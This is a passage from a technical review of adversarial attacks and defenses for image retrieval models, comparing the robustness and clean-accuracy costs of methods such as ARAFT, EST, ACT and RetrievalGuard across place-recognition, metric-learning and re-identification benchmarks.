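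| Model | Test set | Pretrained: clean | Plain training: clean | ARAFT: clean | ARAFT: 2/255 | ARAFT: 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperVLAD | MSLS | 68.9 | 46.2 | 59.4 | 38.0 | 14.8 |
| SuperVLAD | Pitts30k | 92.3 | 86.8 | 90.7 | 76.4 | 50.1 |
| SuperVLAD | SPED | 90.0 | 63.1 | 68.9 | 45.1 | 22.4 |
| SuperVLAD | Nordland | 85.7 | 50.8 | 68.7 | 24.7 | 3.7 |
| BoQ | MSLS | 74.5 | 52.7 | 65.1 | 45.5 | 21.7 |
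| BoQ | Pitts30k | 93.7 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 78.8 | 54.0 |
| BoQ | SPED | 92.6 | 63.3 | 69.0 | 47.5 | 23.6 |
| BoQ | Nordland | 90.7 | 49.8 | 71.9 | 27.6 | 4.9 |

At 2/255, ARAFT and plain training are about equally robust. ARAFT averages 46.1% on SuperVLAD and 49.8% on BoQ, while plain training averages 46.4% and 47.2%. ARAFT's clean R@1 is ten to eleven points higher on average, so it is the better choice at this budget.

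At 4/255, plain training is ahead by an average of 9.2 points on SuperVLAD and 5.6 on BoQ, and the difference is statistically significant on every test set. The gap is wider at 8/255, twice the training budget, where ARAFT keeps 0.0% to 6.4% and plain training keeps 0.4% to 31.0%. At 1/255, ARAFT is ahead on all four test sets with both models.

Kira and colleagues tuned everything on SuperVLAD and applied the same settings to BoQ, which makes the BoQ results more convincing than if they had tuned again. But both models use the same DINOv2 backbone, so this doesn't test the method on a very different network.

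### What the reference term contributes

The ablations on SuperVLAD suggest that the reference term causes both ARAFT's high clean accuracy and its weakness at 4/255. The table gives R@1 for each version at its most robust checkpoint.

| Positive | Ranking loss | Weight of reference term | MSLS: clean | 4/255 | Nordland: clean | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest | Soft rank | 1 | 59.4 | 14.8 | 68.7 | 3.7 |
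| Hardest | Soft rank | 2 | 60.4 | 11.8 | 71.0 | 3.4 |
| Closest | Soft rank | 1 | 60.4 | 10.3 | 70.4 | 2.4 |
| Closest | Hinge | 1 | 59.7 | 10.9 | 71.4 | 2.6 |
| Closest | Soft rank | 0 | 50.0 | 19.8 | 58.0 | 8.0 |

In the versions that use the closest positive, removing the reference term lowers clean R@1 by 10.4 points on MSLS and 12.4 on Nordland, but it nearly doubles R@1 under attack on MSLS and more than triples it on Nordland. Perhaps the pretrained embeddings depend partly on fine detail that a perturbation of 4/255 can overwrite. A model would have to ignore that detail to be robust, and the reference term would keep it from doing so.

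Replacing the soft rank with a simple hinge made almost no difference with the closest positive, and both versions had a validation robust score of 42.1. Kira and colleagues did not try the hinge with the hardest positive and the reference term together. Still, ARAFT's advantage over plain training probably comes from the reference term and not from its more elaborate ranking loss.

Besides the gain on validation images mentioned earlier, the hardest positive raised R@1 at 4/255 on all four test sets, with the largest gain on Pitts30k, from 42.9% to 50.1%. It lowered clean R@1 by 0.1 to 2.5 points.

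Shorter trials of 12 epochs, with the closest positive, determined the other settings. Within the five-point limit, the robust score was 4.8 with a reference weight of 0.1, 35.4 with a weight of 1 and 30.7 with a weight of 10. The score never rose above 0.15 with the first four or eight blocks of DINOv2 frozen, so the whole network had to be trained. Adding two other kinds of attack to the training lowered the score from 35.4 to 6.3.

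### Checks for gradient masking

A model can appear robust because its gradients mislead the attack, a problem called gradient masking. Kira and colleagues checked for this on SuperVLAD. At 4/255, the 100-step attack and a plain 20-step PGD attack gave results within 0.4 points of each other on every test set. On MSLS, neither 500 steps nor three restarts changed R@1. R@1 never rose as the perturbation budget grew, and it fell to zero at about 32/255.

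These sensible checks make it unlikely that the attack was badly optimised. But they all rely on gradients, so they would miss a case in which all gradient attacks fail for the same reason. Kira and colleagues ran no gradient-free or transferred attacks and did not repeat the checks on BoQ.

### Clean loss in unfamiliar conditions

The five-point limit applies only to the validation images, and ARAFT loses more than that on most of the test sets. It loses only 1.6 points on Pitts30k with SuperVLAD and 2.5 with BoQ, but it loses 9.4 on MSLS with both, even though the MSLS images come from the same source as the validation set. On SPED and Nordland, where seasons and light differ greatly from the training photos, it loses 17 to 24 points. Plain training loses more on every test set, up to 41.0 points on Nordland.

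Some of this loss occurs even without attacks during training. Kira and colleagues trained a "clean twin" of SuperVLAD on the same data and schedule but without perturbations. The table shows each model's drop in clean R@1 from the pretrained model.

| Test set | Clean twin | ARAFT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSLS | 2.8 | 9.4 | 6.6 |
| Pitts30k | 0.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| SPED | 1.8 | 21.1 | 19.3 |
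| Nordland | 6.5 | 17.0 | 10.5 |

Ordinary fine-tuning accounts for more than a third of the loss on Nordland but less than a tenth on SPED, where adversarial training causes nearly all of the loss.

The reference term probably helps less on these images because training applied it only to street-view photos from GSV-Cities, so nothing tied the embeddings of snowy or badly lit scenes to their original positions. Kira and colleagues point out that the term needs no labels, so a developer could also apply it to unlabelled photos from the place where the system will run. Nobody has tested this yet. Until someone does, Kira and colleagues advise developers to measure the clean loss on their own images.

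## How much the defenses reduce transferred attacks compared with white-box ones

Nearly all the robustness figures so far describe an attacker who has the defended model's weights. Seeing what a defense adds against an attacker who has only a surrogate model requires measuring both kinds of attack on both a defended and an undefended target. All four measurements exist for EST, which trains on images that an attack has altered to move their embeddings as far as possible.

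### EST against transferred perturbations on MNIST

For their 2020 paper, Mo Zhou and colleagues trained five small networks with the same architecture on the MNIST digits, three with no defense and two with EST. They computed CA+ and CA− perturbations on each network and applied them to all five. The table gives the average final percentile of the attacked image. For CA+, the figures for perturbations computed on an EST network come from one of the two EST networks.

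| Attack | Target | Start | White-box | Transferred from an undefended copy | Transferred from an EST copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CA+ | Undefended | 50 | 2.3 | 24.7 | 37.1 |
| CA+ | EST | 50 | 30.3 | 45 | 39.6 |
| CA− | Undefended | 2.1 | 91.4 | 11.6 | 8.9 |
| CA− | EST | 2.0 | 7.0 | 3.2 | 4.9 |

A white-box CA+ attack raises an image's rank by 47.7 percentile points on an undefended copy of the model and by 19.7 on a copy trained with EST, a reduction of 59%. A perturbation transferred from an undefended surrogate raises the rank by 25.3 points without EST and by about 5 with it, a reduction of about 80%. By this measure, EST protects better against transferred attacks than against white-box ones.

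CA− gives the opposite result. EST removes 94% of the white-box effect, which falls from 89.3 points to 5.1, but only 86% of the transferred effect, which falls from 9.5 points to 1.3.

The defenses reduce transferred and white-box attacks by different amounts because an image's percentile doesn't change at a constant rate as the attack gets stronger. The next table shows this with white-box results at four budgets for models with the same architecture. The last row repeats the transferred results from undefended surrogates.

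| Attack | CA+: undefended | CA+: EST | CA−: undefended | CA−: EST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box, 3/255 | 44.6 | 48.9 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| White-box, 8/255 | 33.4 | 47.4 | 6.3 | 2.5 |
| White-box, 26/255 | 12.7 | 42.4 | 15.4 | 3.8 |
| White-box, 77/255 | 2.1 | 30.7 | 93.9 | 7.0 |
| Transferred, 77/255 | 24.7 | 45 | 11.6 | 3.2 |

On the undefended model, CA− lowers a top-ranked image to only 15.4% at 26/255 but to 93.9% at 77/255. Each digit makes up about a tenth of MNIST, so an image stays near the top tenth of the list until its embedding leaves its own class, and then it can fall a long way. At the full budget, the white-box attack pushes the embedding out of its class, but the transferred attack doesn't. The white-box effect on the undefended model is therefore very large, which makes EST's reduction of it look large too.

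In all four columns, interpolating between the budgets gives a transferred perturbation at 77/255 about the same effect as a white-box perturbation at 15/255 to 18/255, roughly a fifth of the budget. EST also reduces the white-box effect at 26/255 by 80% for CA+ and 86% for CA−, the same as its reductions of the transferred effect. On MNIST, then, EST seems to weaken transferred perturbations about as much as it weakens small white-box ones, with no sign that it makes perturbations transfer any worse. However, interpolating between so few budgets is crude, and these networks are very small.

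### Perturbations made on a defended surrogate

An attacker who expects an EST-trained target can train a surrogate with EST too. In the MNIST experiment, this roughly doubles the effect on a defended target. CA+ raises the image by 10.4 points instead of 5, and CA− lowers it by 2.9 points instead of 1.3. These perturbations have about the same effect as white-box ones at 38/255 to 43/255, which is about half the budget.

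Against undefended targets, EST copies make worse surrogates than undefended copies. With an EST copy as the surrogate, CA+ raises an image by 12.9 points instead of 25.3, and CA− lowers it by 6.8 instead of 9.5. This is probably because a perturbation works by changing the features the surrogate relies on. An undefended model may rely on fine detail that EST teaches a model to ignore, so changing that detail has little effect on a defended target. Two EST models probably rely on similar features.

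Testing a defended model only with undefended surrogates is therefore misleading. If the attacker uses the better surrogate for each target, EST reduces the transferred effect by 59% for CA+ and 69% for CA−. The CA+ reduction is the same as in the white-box case, so the apparent extra protection against transferred attacks disappears. The CA− reduction is well below the white-box reduction of 94%.

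The attacker doesn't need the target model's weights, only a good guess at how the developer trained the model. Many defenses have public code, so the training method may not be hard to guess.

### Surrogates with a different architecture

A real attacker might not know the target's architecture either. Zhou and colleagues also tested undefended networks of three designs on MNIST: the small network above, LeNet (an older design with less capacity) and ResNet-18. When the small network was the target, CA+ perturbations from LeNet raised an image's rank to 35.1%, and those from ResNet-18 raised it to 27.0%. Perturbations from other copies of the small network raised it to 24.7% on average.

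Using a surrogate with a different architecture from the target's reduces the attack's effect by 2 to 10 percentile points, while training the target with EST reduces it by about 20. Even the LeNet perturbations have about three times as much effect on an undefended target as same-architecture perturbations have on an EST target. ResNet-18 was the best surrogate overall, so an attacker may do better with a strong model than with one that resembles the target. Zhou and colleagues add that perturbations transfer between models with different loss functions or distance measures.

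The architecture matters much more on Fashion-MNIST. White-box CA+ raised images to between 1.3% and 16.0%, but transferred CA+ raised them only to 39.6% on average across the six pairs of different architectures, compared with 30.1% on MNIST. Transferred CA− lowered images to between 6.0% and 14.4%. When perturbations transfer this poorly, a defense has less effect to remove, so an 80% reduction on one dataset is weak evidence of the reduction on another.

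Query attacks transferred worst. Zhou and colleagues ran them with the penalty that holds the other top results in place, and QA+ perturbations from a different architecture moved a random MNIST image up the ranking only from 50% to between 40.4% and 45.8%. An attacker who wants to avoid suspicion and lacks the model's weights can do very little with this method. All these cross-architecture tests used undefended targets, so they don't show the combined effect of a different architecture and a defense.

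### Transferred attacks on re-identification models

Bai and colleagues' offline adversarial training for person re-identification shows that a defense can perform very differently against transferred and white-box attacks. A ResNet-50 trained this way kept an mAP of 74.1%, but apparently only against perturbations transferred from the undefended network.

A 2025 comparison by Yuhang Zhou and colleagues includes this defense under metric I-FGSM, which Bai's group developed. With full access to the weights and a budget of 8/255, the attack reduces mAP to 1.4%, compared with 1.3% for an undefended model. A model can therefore resist transferred perturbations almost completely and still have no white-box robustness.

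In the same 2025 paper, Zhou and colleagues tested their defense against transferred attacks. They trained six ordinary models as surrogates, computed perturbations on them with three attacks at 8/255, and applied the perturbations to defended targets. The surrogates include OSNet, a compact re-identification network, and a vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a grid of patches instead of using convolutions. The table gives the mAP of a ResNet-50 with the full defense.

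| Surrogate | Market: FNA | SMA | Metric I-FGSM | Duke: FNA | SMA | Metric I-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 68.5 | 68.5 | 68.5 | 55.3 | 55.3 | 55.3 |
| OSNet | 67.0 | 67.3 | 67.0 | 53.9 | 54.0 | 53.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 66.9 | 67.3 | 67.0 | 53.8 | 54.0 | 53.9 |
| APNet | 66.6 | 67.2 | 66.7 | 54.2 | 54.9 | 54.3 |
| ResNet-101 | 66.5 | 67.1 | 66.7 | 53.6 | 53.9 | 53.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 65.8 | 66.9 | 66.1 | 54.0 | 53.6 | 54.2 |
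| ViT | 62.7 | 64.3 | 62.6 | 51.4 | 52.3 | 51.4 |
| White-box | 32.0 | 50.1 | 37.6 | 26.0 | 40.7 | 31.2 |

Attacks transferred from five of the six surrogates lower the defended model's mAP by less than 3 points. Attacks from the ViT surrogate lower it by up to 6 points on Market-1501 and 4 on DukeMTMC, whereas white-box FNA lowers it by 36.5 and 29.3. The results are similar when APNet is the target. On Market-1501, its mAP falls from 73.3% to 68.6% under the worst transferred attack and to 37.4% under white-box FNA.

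Surprisingly, the ViT is the best surrogate even though it resembles the target least. An undefended ResNet-50 has the same architecture as the target but does less than half as much damage on Market-1501. As with ResNet-18 on MNIST, similarity to the target isn't a reliable guide to how well a surrogate works. Without the ViT, the measured damage would have been less than half as large.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that their method is more robust to black-box attacks than plain adversarial training with FNA, but most of its lead comes from higher clean accuracy. On Market-1501, the full method leads by 1.7 to 2.1 points under transferred FNA and by 1.3 points on clean images. On DukeMTMC, it leads by 0.7 to 0.8 points under transferred FNA and by 0.8 on clean images, so its extra components add no robustness to transferred perturbations on that dataset. Under white-box FNA, the extra components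 add 3.6 points on Market-1501 and 2.3 on DukeMTMC.

### What the re-identification tests leave out

The 2025 experiments don't include an undefended target, so they cannot show how much of the resistance is due to the defense. The perturbations might transfer badly even to an undefended model, because FNA, SMA and metric I-FGSM are white-box attacks with no component designed to improve transfer.

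Studies of classifiers use attacks designed to transfer. *RobustBlack* (2024) selected nine to try against an adversarially trained ResNet-50, including some that transform the input and others that change how the attack uses the gradient. The same techniques might make re-identification perturbations transfer better.

The missing target also matters because the defense lowers accuracy on clean images. An undefended ResNet-50 has a clean mAP of 78.5% on Market-1501 and 68.8% on DukeMTMC. The ViT's perturbations would have to reduce those scores by about 16 and 17 points, respectively, before the defended model ranked images better under the same perturbations. They probably would, since the deep mis-ranking attack, at twice the perturbation budget, reduced the Rank-1 of three undefended systems from about 90% to between 15% and 32% when transferred. But nobody has published the loss for these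 perturbations at 8/255, and if it were smaller than 16 or 17 points, a developer who worried only about transferred attacks would be better off without the defense.

All six surrogates were also undefended, but an attacker could train a defended one because the code for the defense is public. If a defended surrogate doubled the damage, as on MNIST, the Market-1501 model would lose about 12 points to the ViT's perturbations instead of 6, which is still only a third of the white-box loss.

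The next table compares the defenses. Its last column gives the damage from the transferred attack as a share of the white-box damage, measured from the clean or starting value. For the re-identification models trained in 2025, the attack is FNA and the surrogate is the ViT. "Metric attack" again means adversarial training with FNA alone.

| Defense | Target and measure | Budget | Surrogate | Clean or start | Transferred | White-box | Share |
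|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EST | MNIST network, CA+ percentile | 77/255 | Undefended copy | 50 | 45 | 30.3 | 25% |
| EST | MNIST network, CA+ percentile | 77/255 | EST copy | 50 | 39.6 | 30.3 | 53% |
| Offline training | ResNet-50, Market, mAP | 5/255 transferred, 8/255 white-box | Undefended ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 74.1 | 1.4 | Budgets differ |
| Metric attack | ResNet-50, Market, mAP | 8/255 | Undefended ViT | 67.2 | 60.5 | 28.4 | 17% |
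| Full 2025 method | ResNet-50, Market, mAP | 8/255 | Undefended ViT | 68.5 | 62.7 | 32.0 | 16% |
| Metric attack | ResNet-50, Duke, mAP | 8/255 | Undefended ViT | 54.5 | 50.7 | 23.8 | 12% |
| Full 2025 method | ResNet-50, Duke, mAP | 8/255 | Undefended ViT | 55.3 | 51.4 | 26.0 | 13% |
| ARAFT | SuperVLAD, average R@1 | 4/255 | No transfer test | 71.9 | Not tested | 22.8 | Unknown |

The scores given earlier for anti-collapse triplets, hardness manipulation and CA-TRIDE also come from white-box attacks. Kira and colleagues cite work by Malone and others, who found that FGSM perturbations transferred from another model harmed undefended place-recognition systems, but less than attacks on the systems' own features did.

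### Does white-box resistance imply transfer resistance?

In their 2021 paper, Mo Zhou and colleagues deliberately left transferred attacks out of the ERS. They argue that a perturbation that works across models is much harder to find than one made for a single model, so a transferred attack is "more likely to fail" against a model that resists white-box attacks. They therefore consider white-box attacks representative enough.

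There is a precise version of this argument. Let $D(\delta)$ be the damage that a perturbation $\delta$ does to the target. For any transferred perturbation within the budget,

$$D(\delta_{\text{transferred}}) \;\le\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} D(\delta) \;\approx\; D(\delta_{\text{PGD}}).$$

The inequality is true by definition, because the maximum is taken over a set of perturbations that includes the transferred one. The same holds for a universal perturbation, a single pattern that the attacker adds to every image. On undefended MNIST models, Zhou and colleagues found that a universal pattern raised images to 18.1%, compared with 2.1% for perturbations computed separately for each image.

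White-box and transferred attacks can be compared this way only if they have the same goal. On Market-1501, the full 2025 re-identification defense keeps an mAP of 50.1% under white-box SMA, but its mAP could fall lower under transferred FNA, which has a different goal. White-box FNA reduces the same model's mAP to 32.0%. The ERS partly addresses this problem by including nine attacks with different goals, although an attacker may have a goal that none of them covers.

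The comparison also requires equal perturbation budgets. Because perturbations can lose strength in transfer, an attacker has a reason to use larger ones, and the deep mis-ranking attack used 16/255. A white-box result at 8/255 does not bound the damage from a 16/255 perturbation.

The approximation on the right is the weakest part because it assumes that PGD gets close to the worst perturbation within the budget, which nobody can prove for a deep network. This assumption usually fails because of gradient masking. If the target's loss is almost flat around an image, or changes direction at every small step, PGD ends at a harmless perturbation. A surrogate without this problem has useful gradients, so a perturbation computed on it may do more damage to the target than one computed with the target's own gradients.

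A transferred attack is therefore a useful check on a white-box evaluation. If it does more damage than the white-box attack with the same goal and budget, the white-box result is wrong. The MTER result on MNIST should be checked this way, because the iterated attack probably got stuck.

The EST and 2025 re-identification models pass this check, since every transferred attack in the tables above does less damage than its white-box counterpart. But the check isn't very sensitive. On the re-identification models, the strongest transferred attack does only about a sixth of the white-box damage, so it would expose masking only if PGD had missed most of the possible damage. Transferring attacks from defended surrogates would be a stricter test.

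Even where the argument holds, it gives only a lower bound on accuracy under transferred attack. ARAFT's gradient-based checks found no masking, so a transferred attack with the same goal should leave the SuperVLAD model with an average R@1 of at least about 23% at 4/255. The model's R@1 on clean images is 72%, and the true figure could be anywhere between the two, which doesn't much help a developer who keeps the weights secret. The bound is useless for models with little white-box robustness. The offline-trained re-identification model and an undefended one both have an mAP near zero under white-box attack, but they might behave quite differently under transferred perturbations.

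ARAFT would be an interesting case to test because the pretrained SuperVLAD and BoQ models are public, so any attacker can use them as surrogates. The reference term also ties the defended model's embeddings to those of the corresponding public model. Perturbations made on the public model might therefore transfer better than usual, or the training might have removed the weaknesses they exploit.

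White-box tests should still come first, because weights can leak and many models are public. But an operator who needs to know what an attacker without the weights can do also needs a transfer test. In face recognition, the *RobFR* benchmark (2020) already tests a wide range of models against both white-box and black-box attacks.

### RetrievalGuard's guarantee against any source of perturbation

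*RetrievalGuard*, the method by Wu and colleagues mentioned earlier, calculates a certified radius for each query. No perturbation smaller than this radius can make the nearest gallery image an incorrect one, whether the attacker computes it on the target, on a surrogate or by a method not yet known. Gradient masking doesn't affect this guarantee, because the proof doesn't depend on testing any attack.

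The method replaces a model $h$ with a smoothed version that averages the embeddings of many noisy copies of the image:

$$g(x) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\,\sigma^2 I)}\,[h(x+z)].$$

Here $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The noisy copies of an image and those of its perturbed version form two clouds that mostly overlap when the perturbation is small. The two averages then can't differ by much, however erratic the original model is. For embeddings of length one and a perturbation of Euclidean size $r$, the smoothed embedding moves by at most

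$$2\Big(\Phi\big(\tfrac{r}{2\sigma}\big) - \Phi\big(-\tfrac{r}{2\sigma}\big)\Big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

Now let $\gamma$ be the query's distance to the nearest wrong gallery image minus its distance to the nearest correct one. By the triangle inequality, the correct image stays ahead as long as the query's embedding moves by less than $\gamma/2$. Setting the largest possible movement equal to $\gamma/2$ and solving for $r$ gives the certified radius,

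$$r = 2\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\Big(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\gamma}{8}\Big).$$

Suppose the nearest correct image is at a distance of 0.52 and the nearest wrong one at 1.00, as in the circle example. Then $\gamma$ is 0.48, and with $\sigma = 1$, the strongest noise that Wu and colleagues tried, the radius is 0.30.

In practice the radius is a little smaller, because the developer can only estimate the average. Wu and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and subtracted enough from $\gamma$ to be 99% sure of the result. With their 128-dimensional embeddings, the deduction is about 0.07, which lowers the radius in the example to 0.26. They also reject about 4% of queries that the estimated model gets right, because the deduction is at least as large as $\gamma$. With 10,000 copies, they reject 14%.

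These radii are tiny compared with the perturbations used in the rest of this literature. Images there have 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, or about 150,000 values. Changing every value by 8/255 gives a perturbation with a Euclidean size of 12.2, about 47 times the radius in the example.

A wider gap between the correct and wrong images would make little difference. The largest possible $\gamma$ is 2, which gives a radius of 1.35 at $\sigma = 1$, while changing every value by one brightness level amounts to 1.52. With the settings that Wu and colleagues tested, the guarantee therefore can't cover an attack with a budget of 1/255 on the whole image, no matter how good the model is. It could cover changes of one brightness level to part of the image, about 3% of the values in the example.

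More noise would increase the radius but make the images harder to recognise. Wu and colleagues found that weak noise gives high certified R@1 at small radii and none at large ones, while strong noise extends the radius but lowers R@1. Training the original model on noisy images helped at every noise level, and using embeddings with more dimensions also helped.

The guarantee covers only the nearest image, so it can't protect mAP, which also depends on the rest of the list. Computing it takes about three minutes per image on the GPU that Wu and colleagues used. The gallery needs smoothed embeddings too, and at that rate a gallery of 10,000 images would take about three weeks.

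## What robustness costs in clean retrieval and training time

Adversarial training takes longer than standard training and usually lowers accuracy on clean images, which are nearly all the images in most systems. Unlike RetrievalGuard's smoothing, it does not slow searches.

The table gives clean R@1 for ResNet-18 models trained at 8/255. EST, ACT and HM use 32 attack steps in training, and CA-TRIDE uses 16. HM includes the intra-class loss. The last three columns give the break-even share, which is the percentage of queries an attacker would have to perturb before the defended model returned more correct first results than the undefended one.

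| Training | Clean R@1: CUB | CARS | SOP | Break-even: CUB | CARS | SOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 53.9 | 62.5 | 62.9 | | | |
| EST | 8.5 | 30.7 | 46.0 | 100 | 98 | 70 |
| ACT | 27.5 | 43.4 | 47.5 | 74 | 56 | 42 |
| HM | 34.9 | 60.2 | 46.8 | 53 | 7 | 30 |
| CA-TRIDE | 34.9 | 60.7 | 48.3 | 48 | 5 | 27 |

The break-even share follows from the clean loss and from the lowest R@1 under the embedding shift, learning-to-misrank and greedy top-1 misranking attacks. The undefended model's lowest R@1 is zero on all three datasets. If a defense lowers clean R@1 from $C_0$ to $C_d$ and keeps $A_d$ under attack, the share is

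$$p = \frac{C_0 - C_d}{C_0 - C_d + A_d}.$$

On SOP, ACT loses 15.4 points on clean images and keeps 21.2% under attack, so $p = 15.4/36.6$, or 42%. This $p$ is only a rough guide because it treats all wrong first results as equally bad. In a face-matching system, one successful attack may matter far more than many ordinary errors.

According to Kira and colleagues, earlier ranking defenses lose about 15 to 26 points in clean retrieval on CUB and SOP. That range fits ACT, HM and CA-TRIDE, but EST loses 45.4 points on CUB. Re-identification defenses also lose 10 to 20 points of clean mAP on the main benchmarks.

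HM and CA-TRIDE seem to reduce clean retrieval accuracy very little on CARS, but the undefended model there is a weak baseline. Its mAP is 23.8%, compared with 33.9% for HM and 30.3% for EST with eight attack steps. EST is unlikely to improve the whole ranking that much, so the undefended model was probably poorly trained. Mo Zhou and colleagues note that their undefended models overfit because they were trained for as many epochs as the defended ones. Zhou and Patel reused the undefended scores from that paper, which come from models trained on random triplets, although HM trains on soft-hard ones. When they retrained undefended CUB models with three other kinds of sampling, clean R@1 was 2.3 to 4.3 points higher than in the older paper. HM's clean R@1 on CUB is 20.8 points below that of their undefended soft-hard model (55.7%), compared with 19.0 points below the reused score.

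Tian and colleagues list 58.9% for the undefended CUB model. This is probably a misprint, because the other three clean scores in that row are identical to those of the older model, which scored 53.9%.

### Known and unseen classes

Clean R@1 on MNIST falls only slightly, from 99.0% without a defense to 98.3% with EST and 98.6% with ACT. The test digits belong to the same ten classes as the training digits, so the network only has to place a new 7 in the region it already uses for sevens.

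CUB and CARS test the model on bird species and car models that were not in its training data, so it can separate them only with features it learned from other birds or cars. Adversarial training discourages features that a small perturbation can overwrite, and some of these may be the fine details that distinguish similar species. The model can therefore separate its training species well and still confuse new ones.

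Zhou and colleagues link EST's steep losses on CUB and CARS to these unseen classes. This is plausible, but the comparison with MNIST doesn't isolate the effect of unseen classes, because digits are also much easier to tell apart than birds. On Fashion-MNIST, which also tests on known classes, EST loses 9.0 points and ACT loses 8.2. The products in SOP's standard test set are also new to the model, yet EST loses only about half as much there as on CARS. A better test would split one dataset two ways, once with known test classes and once with unseen ones.

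### One attack step or many

A developer can reduce the loss in clean retrieval performance by training with a weaker attack. Zhou and colleagues replaced the 32-step attack with a single-step attack (FGSM).

| Training | Dataset | Clean R@1: one step | 32 steps | ERS: one step | 32 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EST | CUB | 47.7 | 8.5 | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| EST | CARS | 62.3 | 30.7 | 3.4 | 7.3 |
| EST | SOP | 58.4 | 46.0 | 5.8 | 31.7 |
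| ACT | CUB | 31.4 | 27.5 | 18.9 | 33.9 |
| ACT | CARS | 43.6 | 43.4 | 26.5 | 38.6 |
| ACT | SOP | 53.6 | 47.5 | 40.5 | 50.8 |

On SOP, training ACT with one step instead of 32 raises clean R@1 by 6.1 points but lowers ERS by 10.3 points. The lowest R@1 under attack also falls, from 21.2% to 12.1%. The one-step model returns more correct first results than the 32-step model only if the attacker perturbs fewer than about 40% of queries, and at that rate the undefended model does better than both. By this measure, one-step ACT is never the best of the three. One-step EST is worse still, with an ERS on CUB and CARS slightly below that of an undefended model.

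Each of these figures appears to come from a single trained model. The scores average attacks over the whole test set, which doesn't show how much results would vary between training runs. The direction of the effect is still well supported, because the single step gives higher clean R@1 and lower ERS in all ten pairs of models, counting those for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The size of the effect is much less certain, and ACT's gain of 0.2 points on CARS is too small to be meaningful.

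Zhou and Patel varied the number of steps for HM on CUB, without the intra-class loss. Clean R@1 was 47.5% with two steps, 42.7% with four, 38.0% with eight and 36.5% with 32, while the ERS rose from 11.7 to 20.8, 32.4 and 35.9. Most of the change occurs between two and eight steps, and eight is the smallest number of 1/255 steps that can use the whole budget.

At eight steps, EST also does better than ACT on clean images, with 37.1% on CUB, 57.1% on CARS and 52.7% on SOP, compared with 30.6%, 46.8% and 45.3% for ACT. The claim that ACT generalises better to clean images therefore holds for the 32-step models but not for the eight-step ones. The number of steps may not be the reason, because the two sets of models come from different papers and use different learning rates. EST's very low 8.5% on CUB at 32 steps may also be partly due to the older set-up. EST's higher clean accuracy at eight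 steps comes with little robustness, as its ERS on CUB is only 7.9.

### Semi-hard and soft-hard triplets

The choice of triplets changes clean accuracy more than most changes to the attack. The next table shows ACT on CUB with 32 steps.

| Sampling | No defense: clean R@1 | ACT: clean R@1 | ACT: ERS | ACT: lowest R@1 under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 53.9 | 27.5 | 33.9 | 9.4 |
| Semi-hard | 39.7 | 20.3 | 39.4 | 9.0 |
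| Soft-hard | 53.4 | 39.4 | 24.2 | 11.3 |

The ERS column fits the earlier finding that ACT needs an attack that nearly succeeds. Zhou and colleagues point out that the positive and the negative start farther apart in soft-hard triplets, so the attack more often fails to bring them together.

Compared with random triplets, soft-hard sampling scores 11.9 points higher on clean images and 9.7 points lower on ERS, but its R@1 under the strongest attack is slightly higher. ERS falls mainly because an attacker can push chosen images much farther down the list. QA− moves a top image 60.4% of the way down, compared with 32.2% with random triplets. An operator who cares only about the first result has no reason here to prefer random triplets, and semi-hard triplets are an even worse choice.

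HM shows the same pattern. In the version that takes its target hardness from semi-hard triplets, starting from soft-hard instead of random triplets raises clean R@1 from 23.1% to 35.3% and the lowest R@1 under attack from 11.7% to 14.9%, but slightly lowers the ERS. Zhou and Patel ran both methods at five step counts, and soft-hard sampling improved clean R@1 in all ten comparisons, by 6.5 to 13.6 points. This is the best-established of these effects, although all ten comparisons are on CUB.

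The choice of training triplets also accounts for HM's lead over ACT in clean accuracy on CUB. ACT has the higher clean R@1 when both methods use random triplets (27.5% against 23.1%) and when both use soft-hard triplets (39.4% against 35.3%).

### The choice of network

Without a defense, four networks have almost the same clean R@1 on CUB. They differ much more after adversarial training.

| Network | No defense | EST | ACT |
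|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 53.9 | 8.5 | 27.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 53.3 | 18.7 | 31.7 |
| Inception-BN | 53.5 | 24.0 | 28.9 |
| MnasNet | 54.2 | 17.4 | 23.3 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that a network with more capacity benefits more from adversarial training, as Mądry and colleagues found for classifiers. ResNet-50 fits this, with higher clean R@1 and ERS than ResNet-18 under either defense. MnasNet doesn't fit as well. Zhou and colleagues describe it as having less capacity than ResNet-18, but its ERS with ACT is 2.4 points higher, which they attribute to a better architecture. Because they can use either capacity or architecture to explain a result, their explanation is hard to test with four networks.

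With ACT, the clean scores of the other networks are within about four points of ResNet-18's, a gap no larger than the one between the two papers' undefended models. A single run on one dataset can't establish effects that small. The differences for EST are much larger, and ResNet-18, which all the main comparisons use, has the lowest clean score of the four networks.

A change to training can improve both robustness and clean retrieval. In CA-TRIDE, the extra attack term that improved the ERS on CUB also raised clean R@1 from 32.7% to 34.6%. At 32 steps, however, HM's intra-class loss lowers clean R@1 by 0.9 to 2.1 points on the three datasets. It raises the lowest R@1 under attack by 1.7 points on CUB and 3.2 on CARS, but lowers it on SOP.

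### Passes per update and hours of training

Each attack step needs a forward pass through the network to compute the embeddings and a backward pass to compute the gradient of the attack's objective with respect to the pixels. After the last step, updating the weights takes one more forward and backward pass. An update with $T$ attack steps therefore takes $T + 1$ pairs of passes, compared with one in ordinary training. A one-step attack takes 2 pairs per update, and a 32-step attack takes 33.

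By this count, a 32-step attack takes 3.7 times as many passes as an 8-step attack, but the ERS values given earlier for the two differ by at most 3.5 points for HM and 2.6 for ACT.

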